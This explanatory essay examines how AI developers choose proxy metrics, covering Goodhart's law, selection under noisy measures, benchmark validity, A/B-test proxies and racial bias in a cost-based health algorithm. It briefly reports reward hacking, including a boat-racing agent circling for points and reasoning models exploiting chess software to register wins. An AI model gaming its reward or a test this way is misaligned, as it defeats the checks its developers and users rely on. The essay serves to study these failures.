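# The proxy metrics AI developers choose, and how they diverge from true costs

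## What a proxy metric is and how it separates from its target

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something harder to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, and governments use gross domestic product as a proxy for welfare. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on proxies throughout their work, because the methods that produce modern AI systems work by raising or lowering a number, and what developers want from a system is rarely expressed as a number. The target is the outcome that the developer says it wants, which the proxy stands in for. The two sometimes diverge, meaning that the proxy improves while the target stays the same or gets worse, and the people this harms may never have heard of the metric.

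### How training and testing use a metric

A bank might train a model to catch fraudulent card payments. The model is a mathematical function that estimates from a payment's details how likely fraud is, using many adjustable values called parameters. To train it, the bank collects past payments and labels each one "fraud" if an investigator confirmed fraud and "not fraud" otherwise. These labels are the values the model has to predict. A training algorithm compares the model's estimates with the labels, adds up the errors, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the total, and repeats this many times. The errors are measured against the labels, not against whether fraud actually occurred. A theft that nobody noticed is labeled "not fraud", so a model that fitted the labels perfectly would let thefts of that kind through.

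Other systems learn from a reward instead of labels. The model acts, receives a number, and the algorithm changes the parameters so that actions with high numbers become more likely. In a game, the number may be the points scored. For a chatbot, it usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human judgements to score answers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes all these methods as a search for the parameters that best satisfy an objective. It also notes that the trained model does not fully satisfy even that objective, because the model and the data are finite and the search stops early. A developer could therefore choose a perfect metric and still get a model that departs from it.

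Each kind of test introduces another proxy. The bank will check its model on payments it held back from training, and it will probably train several versions and keep the one with the best score. Developers also compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and run A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) says that a benchmark is valid only as long as scores on it correlate with the underlying capability. A test can also share the flaws of the training data. If the same investigators labeled the held-back payments, a model that misses the thefts they missed will still get an excellent score.

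### Three gaps that are easy to run together

The proxy differs from the target because the bank wants to lose less money to fraud, but its labels include only the fraud that somebody found.

The developer's target can also differ from other people's interests. Cardholders want less fraud too, but they also want their card to work at a petrol station at midnight, and the station's owner wants the sale. A model that met the bank's target exactly might still block many honest payments, and a better proxy for that target would not help the cardholders or the owner. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, uses a wider standard, under which an AI is misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from "the true welfare of relevant humans". The paper treats the problem of combining several people's preferences as part of the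 same subject. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) starts from the economists' principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). Its definition allows for more than one principal, so it can cover cases where an objective suits the bank but fails the cardholder.

The target also differs from the true cost, which is all the harm and expense a system causes, whoever bears it and whether or not anyone measures it. Even if everyone agrees that less fraud is the right aim, the true cost of pursuing it includes the hours people spend on the phone to unblock their cards, the wages of the staff who answer, and the thefts that move to a smaller bank with weaker checks. The bank bears some of this cost. The rest is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision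 caused it.

These gaps need different fixes. Better measurement can bring a proxy closer to its target, but it can't fix a target that other people have reason to dislike. Complaints about a "bad metric" are often complaints about the target itself.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that an observed statistical pattern is likely to break down when policymakers start using it for control. The familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it through Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern. Goodhart's law in this loose form describes what tends to happen without explaining why, and there are several reasons.

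*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants. In its basic model, a regulator cares about a goal but can see only a metric, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the metric equals the goal plus random error, whatever scores highest tends to have both a high goal value and a lucky error. If a team trains a hundred versions of a speech recogniser and keeps the one that does best on a small set of recordings, the winner is probably good, but it also happened to suit those recordings and will do a little worse on new ones. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most fundamental of the four, since it affects every inexact metric.

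Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for high proxy scores leads to cases where the proxy's usual relationship to the target no longer holds, either because the developer fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases or because the world behaves differently at the extremes. Maier and colleagues mention vision models that learn to recognise insects from natural photographs and come to associate them with foliage, so the models can fail when an insect appears against an unusual background. The association does little harm on ordinary photographs, but someone who used such a model to select the thousand highest-scoring pictures from a huge archive might get many pictures of foliage without insects.

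Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the correlation between a metric and a goal. The two can be correlated because one causes the other or because they share a cause, and an action that changes the metric by another route may not affect the goal. The standard AI example is an agent that developers trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Points presumably track progress for people trying to win the race, but the agent learned to circle endlessly, collecting rewards, and did not finish. This is also a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal in a way its designers did not intend.

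Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. Once a mail filter penalises certain phrases, spammers who work out which ones will rewrite their messages to avoid them, and the filter's score becomes a worse guide to spam. Manheim and Garrabrant include Campbell's law in this category, the observation that a social indicator attracts more corruption the more heavily people use it for decisions. They also include the "cobra effect", named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money.

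The categories overlap in practice. Maier and colleagues report that reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, when told to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the game software to register a win once they had inferred that the opponent was too strong. This could be causal, because the model changed the result without playing better chess, or adversarial, because the model acted as an agent under an incentive. The classification depends on how far one is willing to attribute a goal to the model itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends treating the four categories as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses". Identifying the mechanism behind a symptom requires separate evidence.

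### What selection does to a noisy proxy

In the regressional case, suppose each candidate has a true value V and the measurement adds an error E, so the proxy is P = V + E. V and E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1.

Someone who sees only P should expect V to be half of it. V and E have the same distribution, so given nothing but their sum there is no reason to credit one with more than the other:

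E[V | P] = Cov(V, P) / Var(P) × P = P / 2.

Suppose we choose the candidate with the highest proxy score, P, out of 100. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average. P has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41 and the top proxy score is about 3.5 on average. The expected true value, V, of that candidate is half as much, about 1.8. Choosing the candidate with the highest V would have given about 2.5.

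| Candidates | Proxy score of the one chosen by P | Its true value | True value if chosen by V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

As the number of candidates grows, the selected candidate's score overstates its true value by a larger amount. But the true value also keeps rising, and stays at about 71% of what a perfect measure would have achieved. This is not divergence by the definition above, and the developer is still better off for having selected.

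### When over-optimisation is mild and when it does harm

The mild result depends on how the error is distributed. Under a normal distribution, which has a "light tail", very large errors are extremely rare. Under a heavy-tailed distribution they are much more common, so an extremely high proxy score is more likely to reflect a very large error than a very high true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on this tail. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

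Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign form, which the table above illustrates. As the proxy threshold for selecting candidates becomes very high, the correlation between proxy and goal among those selected fades towards zero, so the proxy can hardly rank them, but the expected goal keeps rising. They also drop the assumption that error and goal are independent, and show that the outcome depends on how the two are related as well as on how heavy the error's tail is. In one case, the error has a heavy tail and large errors tend to occur with small values of the goal. Raising the proxy then drives the expected goal down to its minimum and, surprisingly, does so faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter.

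In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied training against a reward model with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. If the reward model's error is light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets true usefulness rise without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some versions of the trained model reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring, but they warn that future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed.

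Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that a developer who cannot write down the true goal cannot know the tail of the error either, and so cannot tell in advance when optimisation will turn harmful. They consider the strong form a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves free, and they call for a limit on optimisation. They seem right about what the developer cannot know. But not knowing the tail is not evidence that it is heavy, so their argument supports caution better than it supports treating the strong form as the default.

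### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Besides being noisy, a proxy can omit something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. In the model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, each with a minimum value. A person's utility (the overall value of a state to that person) rises with every attribute. Because resources are limited, the attributes cannot all be high at once, and beyond some point more of one means less of another. The AI system receives a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and it changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

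If that process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Suppose an omitted attribute is still above its floor. Lowering it slightly leaves the proxy unchanged and frees resources that the system can use to raise an attribute the proxy counts. That increases the proxy, so the proxy was not yet at its maximum.

Their example is a system that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. In a version with starting values chosen for this report, no attribute can fall below zero, revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, so utility starts at 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards them, utility at first rises, peaking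 at 20 when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy is only 10 at that point, so the system keeps shifting resources until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are zero, and utility is about 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the proxy would not see utility fall.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem makes the stronger claim that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off. The theorem requires compactness, which means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each attribute, together with some regularity assumptions, are enough to satisfy this condition. The theorem also requires that the lowest possible value of some omitted attribute be low enough.

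*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) derives two remedies. The first is for the system to leave every attribute the proxy omits exactly as it was, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. The second is for people to update the proxy at regular intervals so that it always counts the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement up to a point, provided that the system wastes no resources and does not change the world faster than people can react. If both remedies are used and the proxy counts the most and the least pressing attributes at each step, the process converges on the best achievable state. The meta-review that NeurIPS published with the paper was favourable but included a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

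### A dispute about what goes wrong

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts this model but rejects its explanation. He also thinks a case against proxies must show more than that simplified metrics distort our values, a complaint he takes from C. Thi Nguyen. Proxies distort our values because they leave something out by definition, but they also have advantages, so distortion alone does not show that using them turns out badly.

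Neth argues that compactness is too weak a condition in one way and too strong in another. In one example, the true value is the sum of two goods, x and y, such as happiness and beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The proxy counts only x, so maximising it gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. The true value falls from 6 to 4.25 for someone who started with 3 of each good, but rises from 4 to 4.25 for someone who started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot be what separates harmful optimisation from harmless optimisation. It also rules out every utility function with a lower limit, but surely a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

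He proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance holds when the best achievable state keeps at least one attribute omitted from the proxy above its floor. Maximising the proxy then misses the best state. Actual Balance holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every achievable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then produces a worse state than doing nothing would.

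This is an improvement, but Actual Balance very nearly assumes the result. The earlier theorem establishes that omitted attributes go to their floors, so the only remaining step is that this would be worse than the present, which is what Actual Balance assumes. It seems to me that Neth has moved the question out of the mathematics and made it one we can investigate case by case, namely whether a particular proxy omits something whose loss no gain elsewhere could make up for.

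Neth doubts the remedies too. Updating the proxy in the way Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe requires knowing how much each attribute matters in each state, and anyone who could measure that would have had little need for a proxy. He has more sympathy for a modest rule of optimising until things get worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. Even this requires people to notice that things are getting worse, and the damage may arrive late or have other causes. He also grants that his results concern the long run and don't show how soon the trouble starts.

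### Telling a failed proxy from a useful one

Much optimisation stops before that point. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most of the reward hacking in earlier literature was benign, and that developers could typically fix it by changing the objective. Their theorems concern fixed objectives that score only outcomes. Under the theorems' conditions, such an objective leads to catastrophe when the agent is extremely capable. Random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable results from the same imperfect objective. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) reports a small practical example, in which experiments tuned the rules around an AI agent in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, against a checker that reports only success or failure. The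 rules that survived told the agent to avoid repeating dead ends and to check preconditions before acting, and the gains carried over to types of task not used in the tuning.

That last comparison made the result informative, because a proxy can rise whether or not its target does. In the selection example, the team sees the 3.5 but never the 1.8. Ulurmak and Kurban accordingly describe the problem as a mismatch between a proxy and an independently measured target. Without that independent measurement, a team can only suspect a mismatch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a correlation in old data is not enough, because a proxy needs validation under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide. Once its model is in use, the bank from the opening example could do this by having investigators examine a random sample of payments, regardless of their scores. Most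 of the sampled payments would be honest, so the check would be expensive for the fraud it found, and it still wouldn't count the hours that cardholders spend on the phone.

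## How developers pick the metrics they train and test on

Developers often know of a better measure than the one they use but have a practical reason not to use it. The bank in the fraud example might well decide that checking a random sample of payments costs too much.

### Why developers settle for a proxy

Developers often choose a metric because the data for it already exist. The bank has years of labeled payments because its investigators needed the labels for their own work, so a project that uses them can start immediately. New labels cost money, and training requires many of them. If an investigator needs twenty minutes to judge a payment, 100,000 new labels would take about 33,000 hours, or about eighteen years of full-time work for one person.

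Developers also need metrics they can compute quickly. A developer who tries dozens of versions of a model in a week needs a score for each within hours, so a program has to do the scoring. A program can check whether an answer matches a key, but it can't easily check whether the answer helped anyone. A company that wants to show that its model beats a competitor's also has to report the metric the competitor reported, even if its engineers prefer another.

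The least obvious reason is statistical. Suppose a product change raises the long-term measure the company cares about by 0.1, and an A/B test estimates that effect with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.2. Teams conventionally call a result statistically significant when the estimate is at least about two standard errors from zero. The true effect here is only half a standard error, so the test will give a significant result about 8% of the time, and about one in eleven of those results will have the wrong sign.

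Now suppose the same change moves a short-term proxy by 0.4, with a standard error of 0.1. That is four standard errors, so the test will detect it about 98% of the time. The company could run a bigger test, but standard errors shrink only with the square root of the number of users, so it would need 64 times as many users to measure the long-term effect as clearly as the proxy.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

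A proxy that moves easily is useful only if it moves in the same direction as the target. Researchers at Google have published two methods for finding such proxies in the records of earlier A/B tests.

Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, worked on a large recommendation system. Its "north star", the measure that the company ultimately wanted to raise, was daily active users, the number of people who use the product on a given day. Their method has four steps:

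1. Collect about 300 past experiments, each 30 days long, with the short-term metrics that the company logged in each.
2. Calculate each metric's sensitivity, which is the share of experiments in which it moved significantly. Also calculate how closely its short-term movements correlate with the north star's average movement in the last seven days.
3. Combine 5, 10 or 15 metrics into a weighted average, and search for good weights. The search they favour divides the range of sensitivity into 14 bands and finds the combination with the highest correlation in each.
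4. Pick one combination from the resulting set, known as a Pareto front, in which any gain in sensitivity costs some correlation.

The last step is a matter of judgement, which includes "product considerations". In the data on 70 candidate metrics, the more sensitive metrics tended to agree less with the long-term north star. The short-term measurement of the north star agreed best but was the least sensitive of all.

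The team then tracked its chosen proxy across more than 500 further experiments over six months. The proxy was 8.5 times as sensitive as the short-term north star. When the long-term north star moved significantly, the proxy also did so 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term north star. The proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction in those experiments, though the team had seen this in less than 1% of experiments in other analyses.

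Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, fold sensitivity and agreement into one number, which they call proxy quality:

quality = corr(N, P) / √(1 + noise variance / signal variance).

N is a change's true effect on the long-term measure, and P is its true effect on the proxy. The noise variance is the square of the proxy's standard error, and the signal variance is the variance of P across experiments. Quality is therefore the correlation between the proxy result a team observes and the true long-term effect.

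The formula also gives the best case for using proxies. Take the standard errors from the example above, and suppose that across a company's experiments the true effects are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the long-term measure and 0.4 for the proxy. Let the true effects correlate at 0.7, which is far from perfect. A team that goes by the sign of its estimate would then do as follows:

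| Measure the team goes by | Quality | How often it gives the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term measure, present test | 0.45 | 65% |
| Proxy, present test | 0.68 | 74% |
| Long-term measure, 100 times the users | 0.98 | 94% |
| Proxy, 100 times the users | 0.70 | 75% |

In this test, the team that measures its target directly makes more wrong decisions than the team that uses the flawed proxy. With 100 times the users, the proxy team makes more wrong decisions, because more data removes the noise but can't improve the proxy's 0.7. This is why Tripuraneni and colleagues argue that the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment.

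To apply the formula, they first have to estimate how the true effects correlate, which nobody can observe directly. The raw correlation is misleading because both metrics come from the same users, so their chance errors tend to move together. For many of the metrics at Google, those errors had a correlation of about 0.6 with the errors in the long-term measure. They therefore fit a statistical model that treats each past result as a true effect plus an error of known size, and use all the tests together to infer how the true effects vary. They then find the weighted average of metrics with the highest quality for a new test of a given size. This is mathematically the same as choosing an investment portfolio with the best return for its risk. Two metrics that carry the same information won't both get a large weight.

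They tried this on 307 A/B tests and three hand-picked metrics, fitting the weights on part of the data and checking them on the rest. One check was a "proxy score". Among tests where the long-term measure moved significantly, it counts those where the proxy moved significantly the same way, subtracts those where it moved significantly the opposite way, and divides by the total. The new proxy scored 0.67. The best single metric and a combination tuned to maximise this score each scored 0.61. Another metric was twice as sensitive as the new proxy but scored only 0.22.

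The new proxy's quality was a modest 0.30, though this was the highest of those compared. Under the same normality assumptions, it would match the direction of the true effect in about 60% of tests, and in many of the others the true effect would be close to zero.

### Harms that no experiment recorded

Both methods take the long-term measure as given. In Zito and colleagues' data, that measure is how many people use the product each day during the last week of a 30-day experiment. A change that kept people awake until two in the morning would count as a success if they came back the next evening. Neither method can give weight to the lost sleep unless past experiments recorded it. The same goes for harm that takes a year to appear or that falls on people who don't use the product. Adding more past experiments of the same kind would make the estimates more precise but would not correct the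 omission.

As a safeguard, Zito and colleagues recommend keeping a "holdback", a group of users who receive none of the changes launched based on the proxy, and comparing them with everyone else over a longer period. Their own holdbacks caught some slightly harmful launches. "Harmful" here means bad for the north star, so a holdback tests the proxy but not whether the north star is the right target. The paper also advises teams to try larger or longer experiments before resorting to a proxy, which is sensible but probably harder for a small firm than for Google.

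Both methods also assume that future experiments will resemble past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this assumption strong and warn that it may fail where conditions change a lot. Goodhart's law suggests that the proxy's correlation with the long-term measure may also weaken once engineers know that launches depend on the proxy. Zito and colleagues refit their proxy every five or six months, which should help if the correlation weakens slowly.

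### How teams arrive at a definition

Few teams have hundreds of past experiments to consult. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how a team chooses a metric without them. One of the two worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company for six months in 2017, conducted more than 50 interviews and took over 400 pages of notes. The paper follows one project at a subsidiary that collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. The project manager wanted to improve the leads' quality so that dealers would keep buying them.

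Staff disagreed about what lead quality meant, and settled on whether a dealer could finance the person. Dealers had different rules, so the team planned to predict which dealer would approve whom. But few dealers told the company whom they had approved, and they had little incentive to. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that differed between suppliers. It then took a shortcut suggested by the business analysts and defined a good lead as a person with a credit score above 500, because market research and word of mouth suggested that such a score greatly improved someone's chance of approval. The resulting models did little better than chance on people with scores near 500, and the company eventually halted the project.

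Each step made some sense given the one before, but no one deliberately decided that a credit score should define a good lead. Almost everyone had some chance of reaching a lender under the dealer-matching plan, whereas people with scores below 500 might have reached none under the cut-off, even if some dealer would have lent to them. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer, because it would have copied whatever biases the dealers already had. They report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics of either version. Data availability, cost and business needs influenced the choice much more.

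A small change in how developers define what a model predicts can change who is affected. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) cites work on selecting taxpayers for audit, in which a model can predict either how much tax someone misreported or whether the amount exceeded a threshold. Although these targets seem similar, they lead to the selection of substantially different groups of people.

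In *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, for about an hour each in late 2023. They asked about past projects and then gave each person a hypothetical task, such as choosing what a model should predict to find students at academic risk. The participants came from the researchers' professional networks and mostly described their work from memory, so the study is better evidence of how such choices happen than of how often they happen.

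These data scientists wanted a label that captured the concept they cared about (validity), but they also wanted one that a model could predict well, was simple to explain, worked in other places and didn't cost too much. When these aims conflicted, they often compromised on validity. They would accept an imperfect measure if the stakes seemed low or if they could compensate elsewhere, but several set a fixed minimum for predictive accuracy. One wouldn't proceed with a project that scored below 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because accuracy is a single number, while judging validity requires weighing several kinds of evidence.

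One researcher, for example, wanted to predict complications of diabetes. Heart problems proved hard to predict, so the researcher switched to a measure of kidney function, which the available blood markers predicted better. But those markers were closely related to the definition of the kidney outcome, so the model may have been predicting little more than its own inputs. The researcher accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but said that using it in a clinic would require more care.

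Other participants borrowed a metric from earlier work. One team building an essay grader adopted the standard measure in its field and found that the most accurate model almost never gave the top mark. Some students submitted 30 to 60 attempts trying to get a perfect score. The team changed the metric only after seeing what the model did.

Improvising did not always lead to bad results. A developer of a mathematics tutoring platform wanted to know whether simpler wording helped weak readers, but had proper reading scores from only a few schools. The team used pupils' performance in an early lesson as a stand-in and checked it against the scores it had. More testing would have been more accurate, but would have taken lesson time away from children. Another participant abandoned a model for detecting coeliac disease despite its good accuracy, because the patients with test results were those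 who had already looked ill to a doctor, and the clinic planned to use the model on everybody.

### What researchers report and what they leave out

Product teams borrow many of their metrics from published research, so researchers' choices of what to measure matter. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) cites a 2021 analysis by Birhane and colleagues of 100 highly cited machine-learning papers, which found that 87% of them valued performance. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) cites the same line of work as evidence that the field prioritised accuracy, generalisation and novelty and treated safety as marginal. This evidence describes the field before today's chatbots.

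Hutchinson and colleagues also reviewed 200 papers from leading conferences in language processing and computer vision. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 tested it on data from the same source distribution as the training data. Only 31 reported whether differences were statistically significant, and 26 gave error bars or something similar. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of testing is reasonable for comparing learning algorithms, but it is much less informative for deciding whether to use a model in a particular workplace. Plain accuracy, for instance, weights every error equally, so labeling a person as an animal counts the same as confusing two kinds of chair. It also leaves out the energy used in training and whether the people who labeled the data were paid fairly.

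The largest recent count concerns language models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 conference articles from 2018 to 2024 and had 29 expert reviewers examine the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. They were looking at construct validity, which is whether a test measures the thing its makers say it measures. The practical reasons for using proxies show up clearly in what they found:

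- 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least some of their scoring, while 13.0% used human ratings.
- 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, and about 39% took at least some of their tasks from whatever was readily available.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

Convenience can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's score on AIME therefore doesn't predict how well the model will handle larger numbers.

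Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Hutchinson and colleagues' figure for significance reporting is also 16%. The two figures show no clear improvement, but they don't prove that nothing changed, because the samples and criteria differ and the periods overlap. Two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately, so small differences between Bean and colleagues' percentages are unreliable.

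The evidence from medical AI is more mixed. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (2026) compares 81 older studies with 96 newer ones, all of models that combine several kinds of patient data. The share that analysed whether using the model to make decisions would be worthwhile rose from 9.9% to an estimated 24.1%, and the share claiming that the model improved care also rose. The share that confirmed the benefit of combining data on outside patients showed no detectable change, at 28.4% of the older studies and 20.9% of the newer ones.

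## Medical spending as a measure of medical need

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses a team of nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use software to identify the patients who should get one. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders can seldom see how these tools work, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one algorithm's inputs, label and scores, along with the patients' later medical records. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, and traced the gap to the label, which was how much a patient's care would cost.

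### How the algorithm picked patients

The algorithm took in a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. Its developer had excluded race. The algorithm used these data to predict the patient's total medical spending in the year ahead, and that prediction was the risk score.

The hospital in the study automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme. It also sent doctors background data on their patients above the 55th percentile and asked whether those patients would benefit. Enrolment also depended on eligibility rules and doctors' judgement, and the programme enrolled about 1.3% of the sample.

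Cost was a proxy for need, which was itself a proxy for benefit. The hospital wanted to give places to the patients who would benefit most, but measuring benefit requires comparing similar patients with and without the programme. Health systems generally assume instead that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. Need is also hard to reduce to one number, whereas insurers already have a dollar total for every patient. Cost was the industry standard, too. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, so a developer who had switched to another label would probably have looked worse in the comparison.

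### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared how many active chronic conditions Black and white patients with the same score had in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for white patients.

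At a given score, Black patients also had worse laboratory results and vital signs, including higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. Based on earlier long-term research, the gap in blood sugar control implied a 30% difference in death rates. The study did not count deaths or measure how much missing the programme harmed patients.

The study simulated a fairer selection to express the gap as places in the programme. The simulation compared the white patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. It repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, Black patients' share of places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

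### Why an accurate cost forecast underestimated need

The algorithm would have passed the usual check for bias, which tests whether forecasts are equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Suppose two groups of patients differ only in how much care they get for each chronic condition, with yearly spending of $3,000 per condition in one group and $2,400 in the other. A perfect forecast predicts $12,000 for both a patient in the first group with four conditions and a patient in the second with five. Better forecasting can't distinguish them, because they will cost the same.

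In the hospital's data, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific illnesses. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active illnesses but only 12% higher costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues describe two ways race could lower spending. The first is poverty, since even an insured patient may live far from a clinic, lack transport, or be unable to leave a job or children for an appointment. The second is the patient's dealings with doctors, including mistrust and discrimination. They cite a trial in Oakland, California, that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients also had lower costs than white patients for specialists and inpatient surgery but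 higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they were getting care late.

*The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) argues that if access to care is missing from the data, the modeller has to work out how access affects costs and how ethnicity affects access, because the data alone won't reveal this. Excluding race from the inputs didn't help here, because unequal access had already affected the costs the model was trained to predict. More data would not have helped much either, because the error consistently understated the same group's medical need.

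### Predicting one thing while hoping for another

Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who both worked on the study, generalised the point in a short paper, *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021). They argue that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it more widely, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, explains why by distinguishing an algorithm's "actual target", which is its label, from its "ideal target". "Label choice bias" arises when the label is a biased stand-in for the ideal target.

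Pulse oximeters estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood from the light that passes through the skin, and they work less well on Black patients. Comparing the readings with true oxygen levels reveals this fault, because blood oxygen is the right thing to estimate. Routine checks miss label choice bias because they compare the forecast with the actual target instead of the ideal one, so a good result can be falsely reassuring. The only way to find the bias is for a person to state the ideal target, choose some measures of it, and check whether people with equal scores have equal values on those measures.

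The playbook gives other examples. Clinics want to predict who will choose to skip an appointment, but their records of missed appointments also include people who couldn't get there. Emergency departments commonly rank patients partly by how many resources a nurse expects them to use, which varies with race and insurance as well as urgency. At one large medical centre, doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and the team converted the list into diagnoses and test results found in the records. Judged against that list, the existing ranking method caught critical conditions much more reliably in white patients. The playbook calls label choice bias far more common than the kind of fault found in pulse oximeters, though this is based on its authors' experience with dozens of organisations and not a systematic count.

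The replacement measures have flaws too. A chronic condition is recorded only if the patient sees a doctor who diagnoses it. If Black patients are less likely to be seen and diagnosed, the real gap is larger than the recorded one of 4.8 conditions versus 3.8.

### An experiment with three labels

Obermeyer and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the label. They trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of active chronic conditions. They then used each model to score the remaining third of the data, and took the top 3% of scores. The table gives each top-scoring group's share of each outcome and the proportion of the group who were Black.

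| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

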